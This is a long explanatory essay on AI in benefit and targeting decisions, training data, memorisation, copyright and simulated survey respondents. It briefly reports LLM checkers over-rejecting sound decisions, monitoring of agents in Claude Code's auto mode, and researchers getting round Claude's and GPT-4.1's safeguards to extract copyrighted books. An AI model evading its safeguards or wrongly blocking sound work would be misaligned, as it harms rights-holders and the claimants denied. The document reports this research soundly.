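2. The main explanation usually lies in the intelligence that identified and assessed the target.
3. If an agent selects and interprets that intelligence, human judgement no longer explains much of the result.
4. Therefore using such agents for this work is incompatible with the judgement that governments have called for.

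The strongest reply is that a military officer still looks at the evidence and decides whether to strike. Davidovic answers with the case of a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence against an innocent man but leaves out his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the police officer's omission explains the mistake.

This comparison is too weak to support Davidovic's conclusion. The police officer left out something that mattered, but a prosecutor with a fair file still has to judge it, even though someone else chose its contents. Commanders have always depended on analysts in the same way. If nobody can judge from evidence that others have selected, then hardly any commander has ever judged a target. A better argument for her would be that a human analyst has judged which facts matter and an investigator can later ask her why, whereas there may be nobody to ask when an agent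 selects the facts.

How much of a formality the officer's decision becomes would also depend on whether she can check the agent's recommendation. She could catch a bad one if she had time to watch the original footage or consult an analyst who hadn't seen the agent's conclusion. With a minute for each target, she would have little to go on except the agent's account. Ruth's officer would be in the same position if a language model summarised the file and left out the doctor's letter that mentions the sister. The officer could think hard about the summary without learning that the letter existed.

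Davidovic considers two further replies. The first is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent. She accepts that this judgement counts for something, but thinks it is too far removed from any particular strike to explain that strike. The second is that people could monitor the agent as it works. She doubts that anyone could follow so many steps in real time without help from another AI system, which would also have to do some interpreting.

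Her paper is more a warning than a record of what armies do. She says it is unclear how far such uses have gone, and that there is no public evidence that Lattice, the battle-management software she discusses most, runs on a language model. But in its January 2026 AI strategy, which she quotes, the US military promises agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Directive 3000.09 may not help much, because it concerns weapons, and software that only assembles intelligence might not count as a weapon.

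Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic. She recommends more testing, safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how remote human judgement can be from the outcome. She also warns against making human judgement the main safeguard where it can't be effective, since a nominal sign-off would be "window-dressing" that distracts from better protection. So she starts close to the displacement view but recommends some of what a supporter of the procedure view would want. If tests showed that the agents led to fewer civilian deaths, her position could satisfy someone who values human judgement only because it prevents mistakes, but not someone who thinks a person ought to answer for each killing.

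### Models that check other models

If people can't read everything that agents produce, companies can have software do some of the checking. With Claude Code's "auto mode", for example, users don't have to keep approving the agent's actions. The programmer and blogger Willison thinks this is safer than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, though he notes that it would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases he discusses.

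A language model used to check decisions doesn't tire over many files, but it has systematic tendencies of its own. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on reviewing restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements, such as price and good service. In half the cases, the recommended restaurant broke one requirement, and a customer review shown to the model revealed this. The researchers kept the recommendation and the evidence the same, but varied the account the model saw of how the recommendation was made. Some versions had no account, others described checking each requirement in turn, and the most elaborate also included a claim that the requirement broken by the bad recommendations had been double-checked.

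Across 4,551 judgements, the models caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations on average, however elaborate the account, whereas a confident account often makes people less vigilant. But the models also rejected more good recommendations as the accounts described more procedure. The share wrongly rejected rose from 39% with no account to 60% with the most detailed ones.

The models had become more likely to reject recommendations, but no worse at telling good ones from bad. Chen and colleagues describe this as a shift in the threshold for rejection. Longer accounts make more claims, and some models seem to treat any claim they can't confirm as a reason to reject the recommendation. The effect was largest in Alibaba's Qwen model, whose rate of wrongful rejection rose from 58% to 96%, and much smaller in two Claude models. Qwen was nearly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation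 as when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence didn't help identify its mistakes.

Some of the wrongful rejections occurred because the models couldn't tell which restaurant each customer review described. Adding labels reduced Qwen's wrongful rejections under the most elaborate account from 96% to 65%. But the rate still rose with the amount of visible procedure in every model except the two from Anthropic.

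Chen and colleagues also work out what the shift would cost. Of 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, the models would miss about 7 bad ones and wrongly reject 195 good ones if they saw no account. With a detailed account they would miss none but wrongly reject 300. The detailed account is worth having only if missing a bad recommendation is at least 15 times as costly as rejecting a good one:

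(300 − 195) / 7 = 15

The experiment used only 19 tasks, all about restaurants, and the evidence of a mistake was always on the screen. A persuasive account might still keep a model from finding an error it has to search for. No people reviewed the same recommendations, so the results don't show whether a model or an officer would check better.

They do suggest a problem for an agency that wants better records. Suppose Ruth's agency has one model draft decisions and another check them, and then tells the first to document its steps more fully so that tribunals can follow them. The checking model might start rejecting sound decisions to pay. Officers would then have more files to review or, if nobody reviewed the rejections, more claimants would lose their benefits. The director chose the threshold of 50 herself, but she might not know that the checking model's threshold for rejecting decisions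 had changed.

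## People's writing and work as training material

The model that drafts Ruth's refusal and the model that checks the draft both learned from text people wrote and from ratings people were paid to give. Some companies have also begun recording people at work for training data. Few of the writers agreed to have their text used this way, and raters rarely learn what decisions the models they helped train later make.

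### Predicting the next word

In the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a passage and gives a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training software then computes a penalty, called the loss, from the probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used:

loss = −Σ log₂ p(word | preceding words)

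The sum covers every position in the text. A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 1 to the loss, and a word to which it gave 1/8 adds 3. Suppose Ruth once wrote "My back hurts again" on a forum, and the model gives her words these invented probabilities:

| Word | Preceding words | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | none | 1/32 | 5 |
| back | My | 1/64 | 6 |
| hurts | My back | 1/4 | 2 |
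| again | My back hurts | 1/8 | 3 |

The loss for Ruth's sentence is 5 + 6 + 2 + 3 = 16. The software then slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. If the model later gives "hurts" a probability of 1/2 and "again" a probability of 1/4, the loss falls to 14. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. They don't separately supply what a back is or whether Ruth was telling the truth. The model learns about pain and benefit rules only so far as this helps it predict what people write about them.

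### What a model keeps of one person

Researchers can also use the loss to measure how much of a text a model has stored. Better predictions let a program compress the text into a shorter file, and the loss is roughly that file's length in bits. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use this to distinguish memorising a passage from learning patterns it shares with other writing. They compare the trained model with a reference model that captures the general patterns, and count the extra bits the trained model saves.

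Suppose Ruth's post also gave her ten-digit phone number. A model can't learn those digits from other people's writing, so unless it has memorised some of them, it has at best a one-in-ten chance of predicting each digit and needs about 33 bits to encode the number. If a trained model needs far fewer bits, it must have memorised some of the number. But a model could predict "My back hurts again" well without ever having seen Ruth's post.

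Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random strings, which have no shared patterns to learn. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised particular passages until they reached that limit, then relied more on shared patterns and kept less about any one passage.

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, which its developers trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens of training text. If Ruth wrote 5,000 tokens on her forum, an even share would give her about ten bits, less than a third of what her phone number requires. (The largest model in the experiments had only 1.5 billion parameters, so this assumes that bigger models store text at the same rate.)

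Models memorise text unevenly, though. In late summer 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to recover eleven books still in copyright from four commercial models (*Extracting books from production language models*, 2026). Most attempts recovered 10% of a book or less. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost all of two books, including 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, whereas GPT-4.1 produced 4% of that novel. The researchers had to get round the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1 to extract the text, but not those of the other two models. They mostly chose books that an earlier study had found heavily memorised in another model, so these results don't show how much of an ordinary book could be recovered.

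Some claims about memorisation go beyond the evidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, criticises a paper reporting that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after a little extra training. Researchers normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, about 37 words, as evidence of memorisation. The criticised paper counted matches of five words, and a phrase as short as "two cups on the table" can easily turn up by chance. It also collected matches from about a hundred times as much generated text as the book contained, using prompts with plot summaries that may have revealed phrases. Cooper published the criticism after people involved in copyright lawsuits asked about citing the paper. Cooper, who also worked on the study with Ahmed, still thinks extra training could plausibly reveal a great deal of memorised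 text.

A famous novelist can therefore reasonably complain that a model contains her book, but Ruth probably can't say the same of her posts unless people copied them all over the web. Her posts made the model very slightly better at predicting how people describe back pain, as did the writing of thousands of others, and nobody could now separate her contribution from theirs.

### Learning from raters' choices

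A model that has only learned to predict text may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common online. Developers therefore tune it with people's opinions of its answers. A rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score r and predicts what a rater would choose:

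P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

Suppose someone who has lost a disability benefit asks a chatbot what to do. Answer A explains how to appeal. Answer B suggests looking for lighter work, because appeals are slow and stressful. Three invented raters, Amina, Boris and Carmen, compare the two. Amina and Boris choose A, but Carmen chooses B because her brother spent a year on an appeal and was ill and in debt by the end.

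With two votes to one, the reward model fits the choices best if A scores 0.69 more than B, since the formula then gives a two-thirds probability that a rater picks A. If the developers tune the chatbot hard towards high scores, it will recommend an appeal to nearly everyone, rather than to two people in three, and Carmen's vote will have almost no effect on what anyone reads. The gap would also be 0.69 if all three raters found the choice difficult and each picked A two times out of three. The reward model can't distinguish general doubt from a firm minority, and it never receives Carmen's reason.

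Whether this does harm depends on why the raters disagree. If Carmen had misread answer B, averaging would remove her mistake, much as a formula removes the noise in officers' decisions. But if she understood both answers and cares more than the others about how an appeal affects a person, she hasn't made a mistake. Averaging then settles a disagreement about values by how many raters are on each side, and the claimant who reads the chatbot's answer can't tell that the raters disagreed.

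### Judgement from people who never saw the case

Preference training complicates the claim that automation removes human judgement, because Amina, Boris and Carmen all used their judgement. So did many of the people whose writing the model learned from. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, say that someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing, through the technology, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers and the raters. If the model at Ruth's agency writes that her sister's help should count in her favour, it may do so because people once made that argument online.

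But none of these people judged Ruth's claim. Carmen spent perhaps a minute on somebody else's question, and she can't answer for a refusal letter she never hears about. Defenders of the displacement view can therefore accept that training a language model takes a lot of human judgement and still object that nobody judged Ruth's claim.

This collected judgement also tends to be least reliable for unusual people. Many people have written about working with a bad back, for example, but far fewer about having a sister who comes along and does the lifting. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi explain that developers who train a statistical model to do well on average accept worse performance in rare situations to get better performance in common ones. The model's output may not show that a situation is rare.

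### Posts that anyone can copy

A developer most likely got Ruth's forum posts by scraping, or using software to copy web pages in bulk. A website's owner can publish a file asking scrapers to stay away, but this is only a request, and it doesn't affect copies already made. The forum's owner decides whether to publish the file, and may prefer to sell the posts.

Ruth would have trouble even finding out whether a developer had used her writing. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much text for anyone to tell reliably, by testing the model, whether an average passage was included. So she would have to rely on the developer to disclose it. California has a law requiring disclosures about training data, but Elon Musk's company xAI is asking the courts to block it, according to the Knight Institute's *Artificial Intelligence*.

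### The authors' settlement with Anthropic

Book authors have had more success, largely because Anthropic got many of the books from pirate sites. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued the company in 2024. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. In 2024 an Anthropic employee asked major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. The company instead bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off their bindings and scanned them.

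Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on the books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission, and called the training "exceedingly transformative". He also held that scanning the books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He assumed that the models had memorised the authors' works, but still found the training fair, partly because the authors hadn't claimed that Claude ever gave users copies.

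The Copyright Alliance objects in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that Alsup gave too little attention to the market for the authors' books. He had accepted that Claude could help less capable writers produce competing books. Ahmed and colleagues report that a German court has ruled that a work memorised inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, though that ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

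Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*. On 20 July 2026 a different judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave the settlement final approval and overruled all 53 objections, according to Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*. The settlement covers 482,460 works, and people filed claims for 440,490 of them. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) estimates a payment of about $3,100 per claimed work after legal fees and other costs. If the author's contract with a publisher is still in force, the publisher gets half by default. Authors whose publishers never registered the copyright get nothing, even if Anthropic downloaded their books. By early September two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees and a class member had appealed over the size of the payments and the excluded books, so the payment date was uncertain.

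The settlement sets no precedent for other companies, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes. It also doesn't give authors a right to payment for training. Under Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought a used copy of each novel for a few dollars and trained Claude on it without asking or paying the author. That price would have reflected little of the books' value to the company. Alsup found that Anthropic prized well-written books because its customers wanted Claude to write well, and that without such books it would have had to spend more on alternatives such as staff writers.

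### People paid to supply judgement

Unlike Ruth, raters know they are supplying training material and are paid for it. Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Raters can have very little bargaining power. Billy Perrigo reported in Time in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had labelled text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, for take-home pay of roughly $1.32 to $2 an hour. They read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could build a filter to detect such material. This was one contract, and the work was labelling rather than choosing between answers, so it isn't a reliable guide to what raters earn today.

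Companies also want examples of skilled office work. News Ghana's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes and Mouse Clicks for AI Training* mentions a January 2026 report that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing anything confidential. A contractor can consent only for herself, and former colleagues may have written much of the material.

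### Recording employees to train agents

In April 2026 Meta told its American employees that it would record how they used their work computers. The software, called the Model Capability Initiative, would capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and take occasional screenshots. According to *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes*, a Reuters report in iTnews, Meta wanted the recordings because its models struggled with tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Employees were told in a memo that they could help "simply by doing their daily work".

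Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents do most of the work while employees direct and review them. He wanted the agents to learn from the moments when employees felt they had to step in. Meta said it would use the recordings only to train models, not to assess performance. But it was planning to lay off a tenth of its staff from 20 May, so employees had some reason to wonder whether they were training their replacements.

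More than 1,500 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's recording of their activity. By early June, Meta was letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). Later that month, the company paused the whole programme because sensitive data it had collected had become visible to the entire company (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) described the programme as suspended in mid-September.

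American law gave Meta's employees little help. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* reports that companies there can generally monitor staff if they give notice. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* cites legal experts, such as Valerio De Stefano, who warn that the same tracking would probably break data protection law in Europe.

Suppose Ruth's agency recorded its officers to teach an agent when to overrule the score. The recording of Ruth's claim might show an officer opening the doctor's letter, leaving the computer untouched for ten minutes and then changing "refuse" to "pay". The officer spent those ten minutes on the phone to the sister. An agent trained on thousands of such recordings might learn which files officers tend to reverse, but it would have their reasons only where they had typed them. It could then pay claims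 that look like Ruth's without anyone making the phone call that justified paying hers.

### Taking, working or sharing

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, who study media and communication, describe practices like these as data colonialism. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019) they argue that companies treat the details of people's lives as a raw material that is free to take, much as colonial powers treated land. They have compared terms of service to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read in Spanish to people who couldn't understand it. By this standard, Ruth didn't consent when she clicked "agree" on the forum. Paying her a little afterwards wouldn't make this right, because she would still have had no power to refuse.

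The comparison with land is imperfect because Ruth still has her posts after a developer copies them, whereas a farmer who loses his land can't farm it. It is also hard to say when using someone's writing amounts to using her, and the complaint that an institution uses people merely as means has the same difficulty. The comparison is stronger when the copying leaves someone worse off. A translator may lose work to a model trained on her translations, and Meta's employees could have lost jobs to agents trained on their clicks.

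Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, and Glen Weyl, an economist, regard supplying data as work and want companies to pay for it, a goal they call data dignity. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), they proposed that people join organisations, somewhat like unions, that would negotiate terms and payment for them, because one person has almost no power to bargain with a large company. They think this would make consent meaningful, since an organisation with millions of members could withhold their data. Lanier has since suggested that when a model gives a valuable answer, developers should trace and pay the people who contributed most to it.

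If developers paid everyone equally, the payments would be tiny. Suppose a company set aside $1 billion a year for the people behind 15 trillion tokens of text. Ruth's 5,000 tokens would earn her:

$1,000,000,000 × 5,000 / 15,000,000,000,000 ≈ $0.33

Tracing contributions would produce larger payments for fewer people. Farrell and Shalizi write in the Knight Institute's essay that someone with the right access to a model and its training text can trace an output to individual sources. Tracing might work for an unusual recipe. For an answer about back pain, which draws on patterns in thousands of people's posts, there may be no short list of people to pay. The Anthropic settlement also suggests that payments would be expensive to organise. Its legal fees and other costs come to about $122 million, even though the settlement covers a fixed list of books.

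Farrell and colleagues are less concerned with individual contributions. They compare language models to libraries, markets and bureaucracies, all of which organise what many people know so that others can use it. A price, for instance, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, but leaves out nearly all the detail. Markets set prices without asking every buyer's permission, so the comparison makes individual consent to the use of shared patterns seem less important. Like Margaryan, they deny that the models are agents, but their account of where the models' knowledge comes from doesn't depend on that claim.

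People who produce information and companies that distribute it need each other, but the distributors profit from getting it cheaply. Farrell and colleagues expect this conflict to be especially sharp with AI because a few companies own the models. With earlier technologies, people had to press for institutions that limited the damage, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking. Whether people are paid for their work and control its use would likewise depend on the institutions they manage to build. These might involve a tax or public ownership instead of cheques to individual writers.

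Libraries differ from language models in ways that matter to authors. A library catalogue directs readers to an author's book, whereas a chatbot can give readers what they wanted from the book without mentioning her. A chatbot can also offer to write the next book in her style, which libraries don't do.

If Ruth withdrew her posts, the model her benefits agency uses would hardly change, and it could still draft the refusal of her claim. To have any influence over training, she would have to act with many other people, as Meta's employees did with their petition. Even then, an organisation of forum users would be bargaining with the company that built the model, and the agency could still decide how to use it on her claim.

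## People as profiles and as simulated respondents

Whichever model Ruth's agency buys, it works from a profile of her recorded features. Her score reflects how things turned out for other people with similar profiles. Researchers have also started using language models to answer questions in a person's place, so an agency might come to think it no longer needs to ask her.

### What a score of 0.3 means

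Suppose the agency wants to predict which claimants will return to full-time work within two years. It finds 100 past claimants who, like Ruth, had a listed diagnosis, seven clinic visits and six hours of work a week. Thirty of them returned to full-time work within that time, so Ruth gets a score of 0.3. (The numbers are invented.)

Tom has the same three features as Ruth and gets the same score. He works six hours because he is recovering from a knee operation, and his employer is adding hours every month. Ruth works six hours because her sister does the lifting. Anyone who knew both of them would expect Tom to go back and Ruth not to. The score can be a poor guide to either of them even if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 30 of every 100 people who get 0.3 do go back.

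Now suppose the agency also knows whether each past claimant had help at work, and whether those without help were recovering from an operation:

| Comparison group | People | Went back | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same three features | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |
| Same features, help at work | 40 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Same features, no help | 60 | 26 | 0.43 |
| Same features, no help, recovering from an operation | 20 | 18 | 0.90 |

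Ruth's score falls to 0.10, and Tom's rises to 0.43 and then to 0.90, because the agency is comparing them with different people. Nothing about Ruth or Tom has changed. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a comparison group the reference class problem.

The agency can't solve this problem just by adding features. Twenty yes-or-no features make about a million (2²⁰) possible profiles, so an agency with 100,000 old claims would have no past claimant who matches most of those profiles. Statistical models deal with this by using data from people whose profiles partly match. The "people like Ruth" behind a real score may therefore share only some of her recorded features.

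### Individual justice

Tom and Ruth could both make the complaint Eric Loomis made about his risk score, that it rests on what other people did. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls the ideal behind this complaint individual justice. It requires a decision-maker to assess people on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalising from a group. He finds the idea in Aristotle, who thought that nobody can "pronounce rightly in general terms" about some things, including human behaviour.

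Computer scientists have a measure with a similar name, individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. Binns points out that a model can pass this test and still be individually unjust, because it equates people with their features. Under the agency's first formula, individual fairness would require Ruth and Tom to get the same result.

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, concludes that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Taken together, his two papers suggest an argument like this:

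1. Individual justice requires someone to assess a case on its own merits, using new information and new reasoning where the case calls for them.
2. A model treats everyone with the same features alike, on the basis of earlier cases.
3. A person can look for information the model doesn't have and consider reasons that nobody planned for.
4. Therefore individual justice needs a person.

Legal scholars have made related arguments about courts. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts the law's traditional method of knowing a person, which is to evaluate the individual carefully, with the algorithmic method, which relies on facts about populations. Sabera, in *Beyond “Fairness”*, argues that using predictions to punish people infringes a right to be treated as an individual. Fairer or more accurate predictions wouldn't remove that objection.

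One reply, which also applies to Loomis's case, is that people generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge may listen to a defendant's whole story and then base the decision on two or three facts.

This reply rules out any version of individual justice that forbids generalising, since nobody could decide a case that way, but it leaves room for a weaker version. The officer can work out which generalisations fit Ruth after hearing about the sister, but only if the officer asks, whereas the agency fixed the ones in its formula before Ruth applied.

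The second premise also doesn't fit language models well, because two claimants will hardly ever have the same features when a model reads their whole files. Binns's argument is therefore stronger against scores based on fixed features than against software in general.

Binns himself sees two difficulties with relying on people. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and one officer may allow for the sister's help when a colleague wouldn't. People may also apply their judgement unevenly. If the agency gave a proper hearing only to claimants who phoned and argued, Ruth might do worse than someone better at complaining.

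### Whether people feel reduced to a number

In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues studied how people react to being scored. They invented cases in which software had refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance, moved them off an overbooked flight, or frozen their bank account. Nineteen people in a British city each read 15 cases and thought aloud about whether the decisions were fair.

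Most cases came with one of four kinds of explanation. Ruth's agency could explain her refusal in the same four ways:

- The weight of each feature: "Six weekly hours: minus 18 points."
- What would have changed the result: "With four weekly hours or more you do not qualify; with three you would have."
- A similar past case: "A previous claimant with seven visits and five hours turned out to be fit for work."
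- Figures for a group: "We refuse 60% of claimants in their fifties."

Several participants found the decisions impersonal or dehumanising. The paper takes its title from one who objected that a decision was "just simply reducing a human being to a percentage". Another complained that there was "no sense of negotiation". But some accepted decisions that were based on a person's own past behaviour or that came with a realistic way to get a better result next time. One participant doubted that fairness applied at all to a computer that just does what someone tells it to.

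The researchers then collected ratings online. When 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. But another 65 people, who saw all four styles applied to the same refusal, tended to rate it as less fair when the explanation described a similar past customer, especially compared with an explanation of what would have changed the result. That is understandable, because describing a past customer makes it obvious that the company is judging one person by what happened to another.

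The evidence about dignity comes almost entirely from the 19 interviews. Binns and colleagues left the usual questions about respectful treatment out of their ratings because people in early tests found them hard to apply to a computer. All the cases were hypothetical and ended badly, and nobody rated the same refusals made by a person. The study shows that some people find scoring demeaning, but they might feel the same about a refusal from an officer who hadn't read the file.

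### Asking a model instead of a person

In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle and colleagues proposed using language models as simulated survey respondents, a method they called silicon sampling. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short first-person backstories with details such as race, age and politics, and had it answer survey questions in character. According to *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), the model could reproduce the distribution of opinions in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters.

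People who write a lot online aren't typical of the population, but Argyle and colleagues thought that researchers could correct for this by choosing backstories in the right proportions:

estimated share answering yes = Σ (population share of group g) × (share of yes answers the model gives as g)

Suppose 80% of the model's simulated claimants under 50 support a new benefit form, and 40% of its older ones do. If 30% of the agency's actual claimants are under 50, the estimate of overall support is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%, even if young people wrote most of the training text. The correction works only if the simulated answers are accurate for each group, a property that Argyle and colleagues called algorithmic fidelity.

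In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) compared the output of four models from 2023 with answers from 3,200 people. Some people answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then checked which set of answers the models' output resembled more.

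For some groups, the models' answers were more like those of outsiders than those of members. On questions about what it is like to belong to the group, this happened in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for white people. When one model was asked about immigration as someone with impaired vision, its answer began with an apology that it might "not be able to visually observe the nuances of the US-Mexican border". Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson think this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write, so text that mentions a group often comes from outsiders. Giving the model a name typical of Black Americans, instead of the label "Black person", usually made its answers more like those of Black participants.

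The models also flattened groups, giving a narrower range of answers than real members did. In 100 responses, GPT-4 typically used only three of five possible positions. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson attribute this to training that rewards the most likely text. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model trained to predict text is penalised least when its probabilities match how often people write each thing, including unusual things. Tuning on raters' choices may matter more, because it can turn a two-to-one preference into a uniform answer. Wang and colleagues also suspect this tuning in the two GPT models, which flattened groups the most.

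### Simulating a thousand people from interviews

A backstory of a few facts gives a model little information about a person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) gave it much more. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and opinions. The participants then took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, along with other questionnaires and experiments, and repeated all of these two weeks later.

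The researchers gave a model one person's interview and had it predict her survey answers, leaving out questions that overlapped too closely with the interview. When participants took the survey a second time, they repeated their own answers only 79.5% of the time, so a simulation can't reasonably be expected to match them perfectly. The first version of the study, released in 2024, reported an accuracy of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this figure is a share of people's accuracy in reproducing their own answers, not the percentage of answers the model got right.

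Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5. The last column here divides each new result by 79.5%:

| Method | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| Sample's most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Model given demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

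A relative score of 87% is only 12 points above the 75% achieved by giving everybody the same answers. The interviews gave the model some information about individuals, but demographic facts added almost nothing to knowing the most common answer. In a smaller test with 200 participants, the model given demographic facts agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about that person 75% of the time. When the interview and survey answers were added, it agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the simulation 64% of the time.

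If the agency simulated Ruth from her recorded features, the simulated Ruth would have no sister unless the model happened to generate one. The real Ruth would very likely have mentioned her sister in a two-hour interview.

Richer information also reduced flattening, where simulated answers vary less than real ones. Simulations based on demographic facts had 70% of the spread in real people's answers, while those based on interviews and surveys had 87%. Newer models don't necessarily flatten less, since the older GPT-4o showed little flattening when given only demographic facts. But interviews didn't help the model predict what people did with real money in games that test generosity and trust. People's accounts of themselves may predict what they will say better than what they will do.

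### Checks against real surveys

Several studies from 2026 compare simulated answers with real ones, and the results depend heavily on what the researchers compare. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that needs no interviews and can run on a laptop. It correctly predicted which way groups differed in 84.3% of cases, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model using demographic facts. (A prediction of no difference counted as half right.)

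The same study measured the simulation's error as the share of people whose answers would have to change for the predicted and real sets of answers to match. On new questions from surveys of a kind the system had been trained on, the error was about 4.5%. Using the national figure for every group gave an error of 5.6%, only about one percentage point worse.

Matching the real totals on each question doesn't guarantee that simulated respondents are realistic. Suppose half of claimants want to apply by phone, half distrust the agency, and the two are unrelated. A simulated sample could match both totals while making everyone who prefers the phone distrust the agency. The agency would then wrongly conclude that it could move people online by winning their trust.

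*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) tests whether simulated people give the same combinations of answers as real people. In its main tests, every language model did worse than a method that draws each answer from the overall results for that question and ignores any link between questions. Park and colleagues found a related problem in simulations based on demographic facts, where the average correlation between two survey answers was 0.36, compared with 0.12 among real participants. This made the simulated people much too predictable. Using interviews and survey answers lowered the simulated correlation to 0.21.

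Accuracy also varies between populations. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore in which simulation was more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malay people aged 35 to 44. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that adding a country's name to the instructions raised the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages in a European survey from about zero to 0.52.

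Because such a small change matters so much, no single test can validate a model for every use. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) recommends testing the specific procedure researchers intend to use, for their intended purpose. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices that every researcher who simulates respondents makes, including which model to use and how much information to give it about each person. A researcher who can try many combinations for almost nothing could keep going until the simulated answers match her view, perhaps without noticing.

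### When simulation replaces asking

Real surveys are slow and expensive. Simulated respondents can give researchers a first idea of how people might react to a sudden shock before anyone has collected data, and can spare people distressing material. Some commercial results are encouraging. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes work with Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated shoppers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as real shoppers did when asked twice.

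Trying out a questionnaire is one of the easiest uses of simulated respondents to defend. *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026) tests whether models can stand in for the people who usually try out a survey, using one about disaster preparedness. Researchers use the simulated answers to improve the wording and plan the analysis, but keep them out of the final data. Ruth's agency could test its new form this way, and real claimants could still point out a confusing question that the simulated ones missed.

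Even piloting a study on simulated respondents has risks, because pilots also help researchers decide how many people to recruit, which depends on how large an effect they expect. Across five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations ranked the effects by size fairly well but typically exaggerated them by a factor of 4.9. The number of people needed to detect an effect is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so a researcher who trusted such a simulation would recruit about 1/24 of the people needed (4.9² ≈ 24).

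Simulating people's responses to policy is a bigger step. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) has simulated adults, based on an international survey of skills, evaluate Canada's national AI strategy. Officials could use such an exercise to find likely objections before consulting the public or to avoid consulting the public at all, and the simulated answers would look the same in either case.

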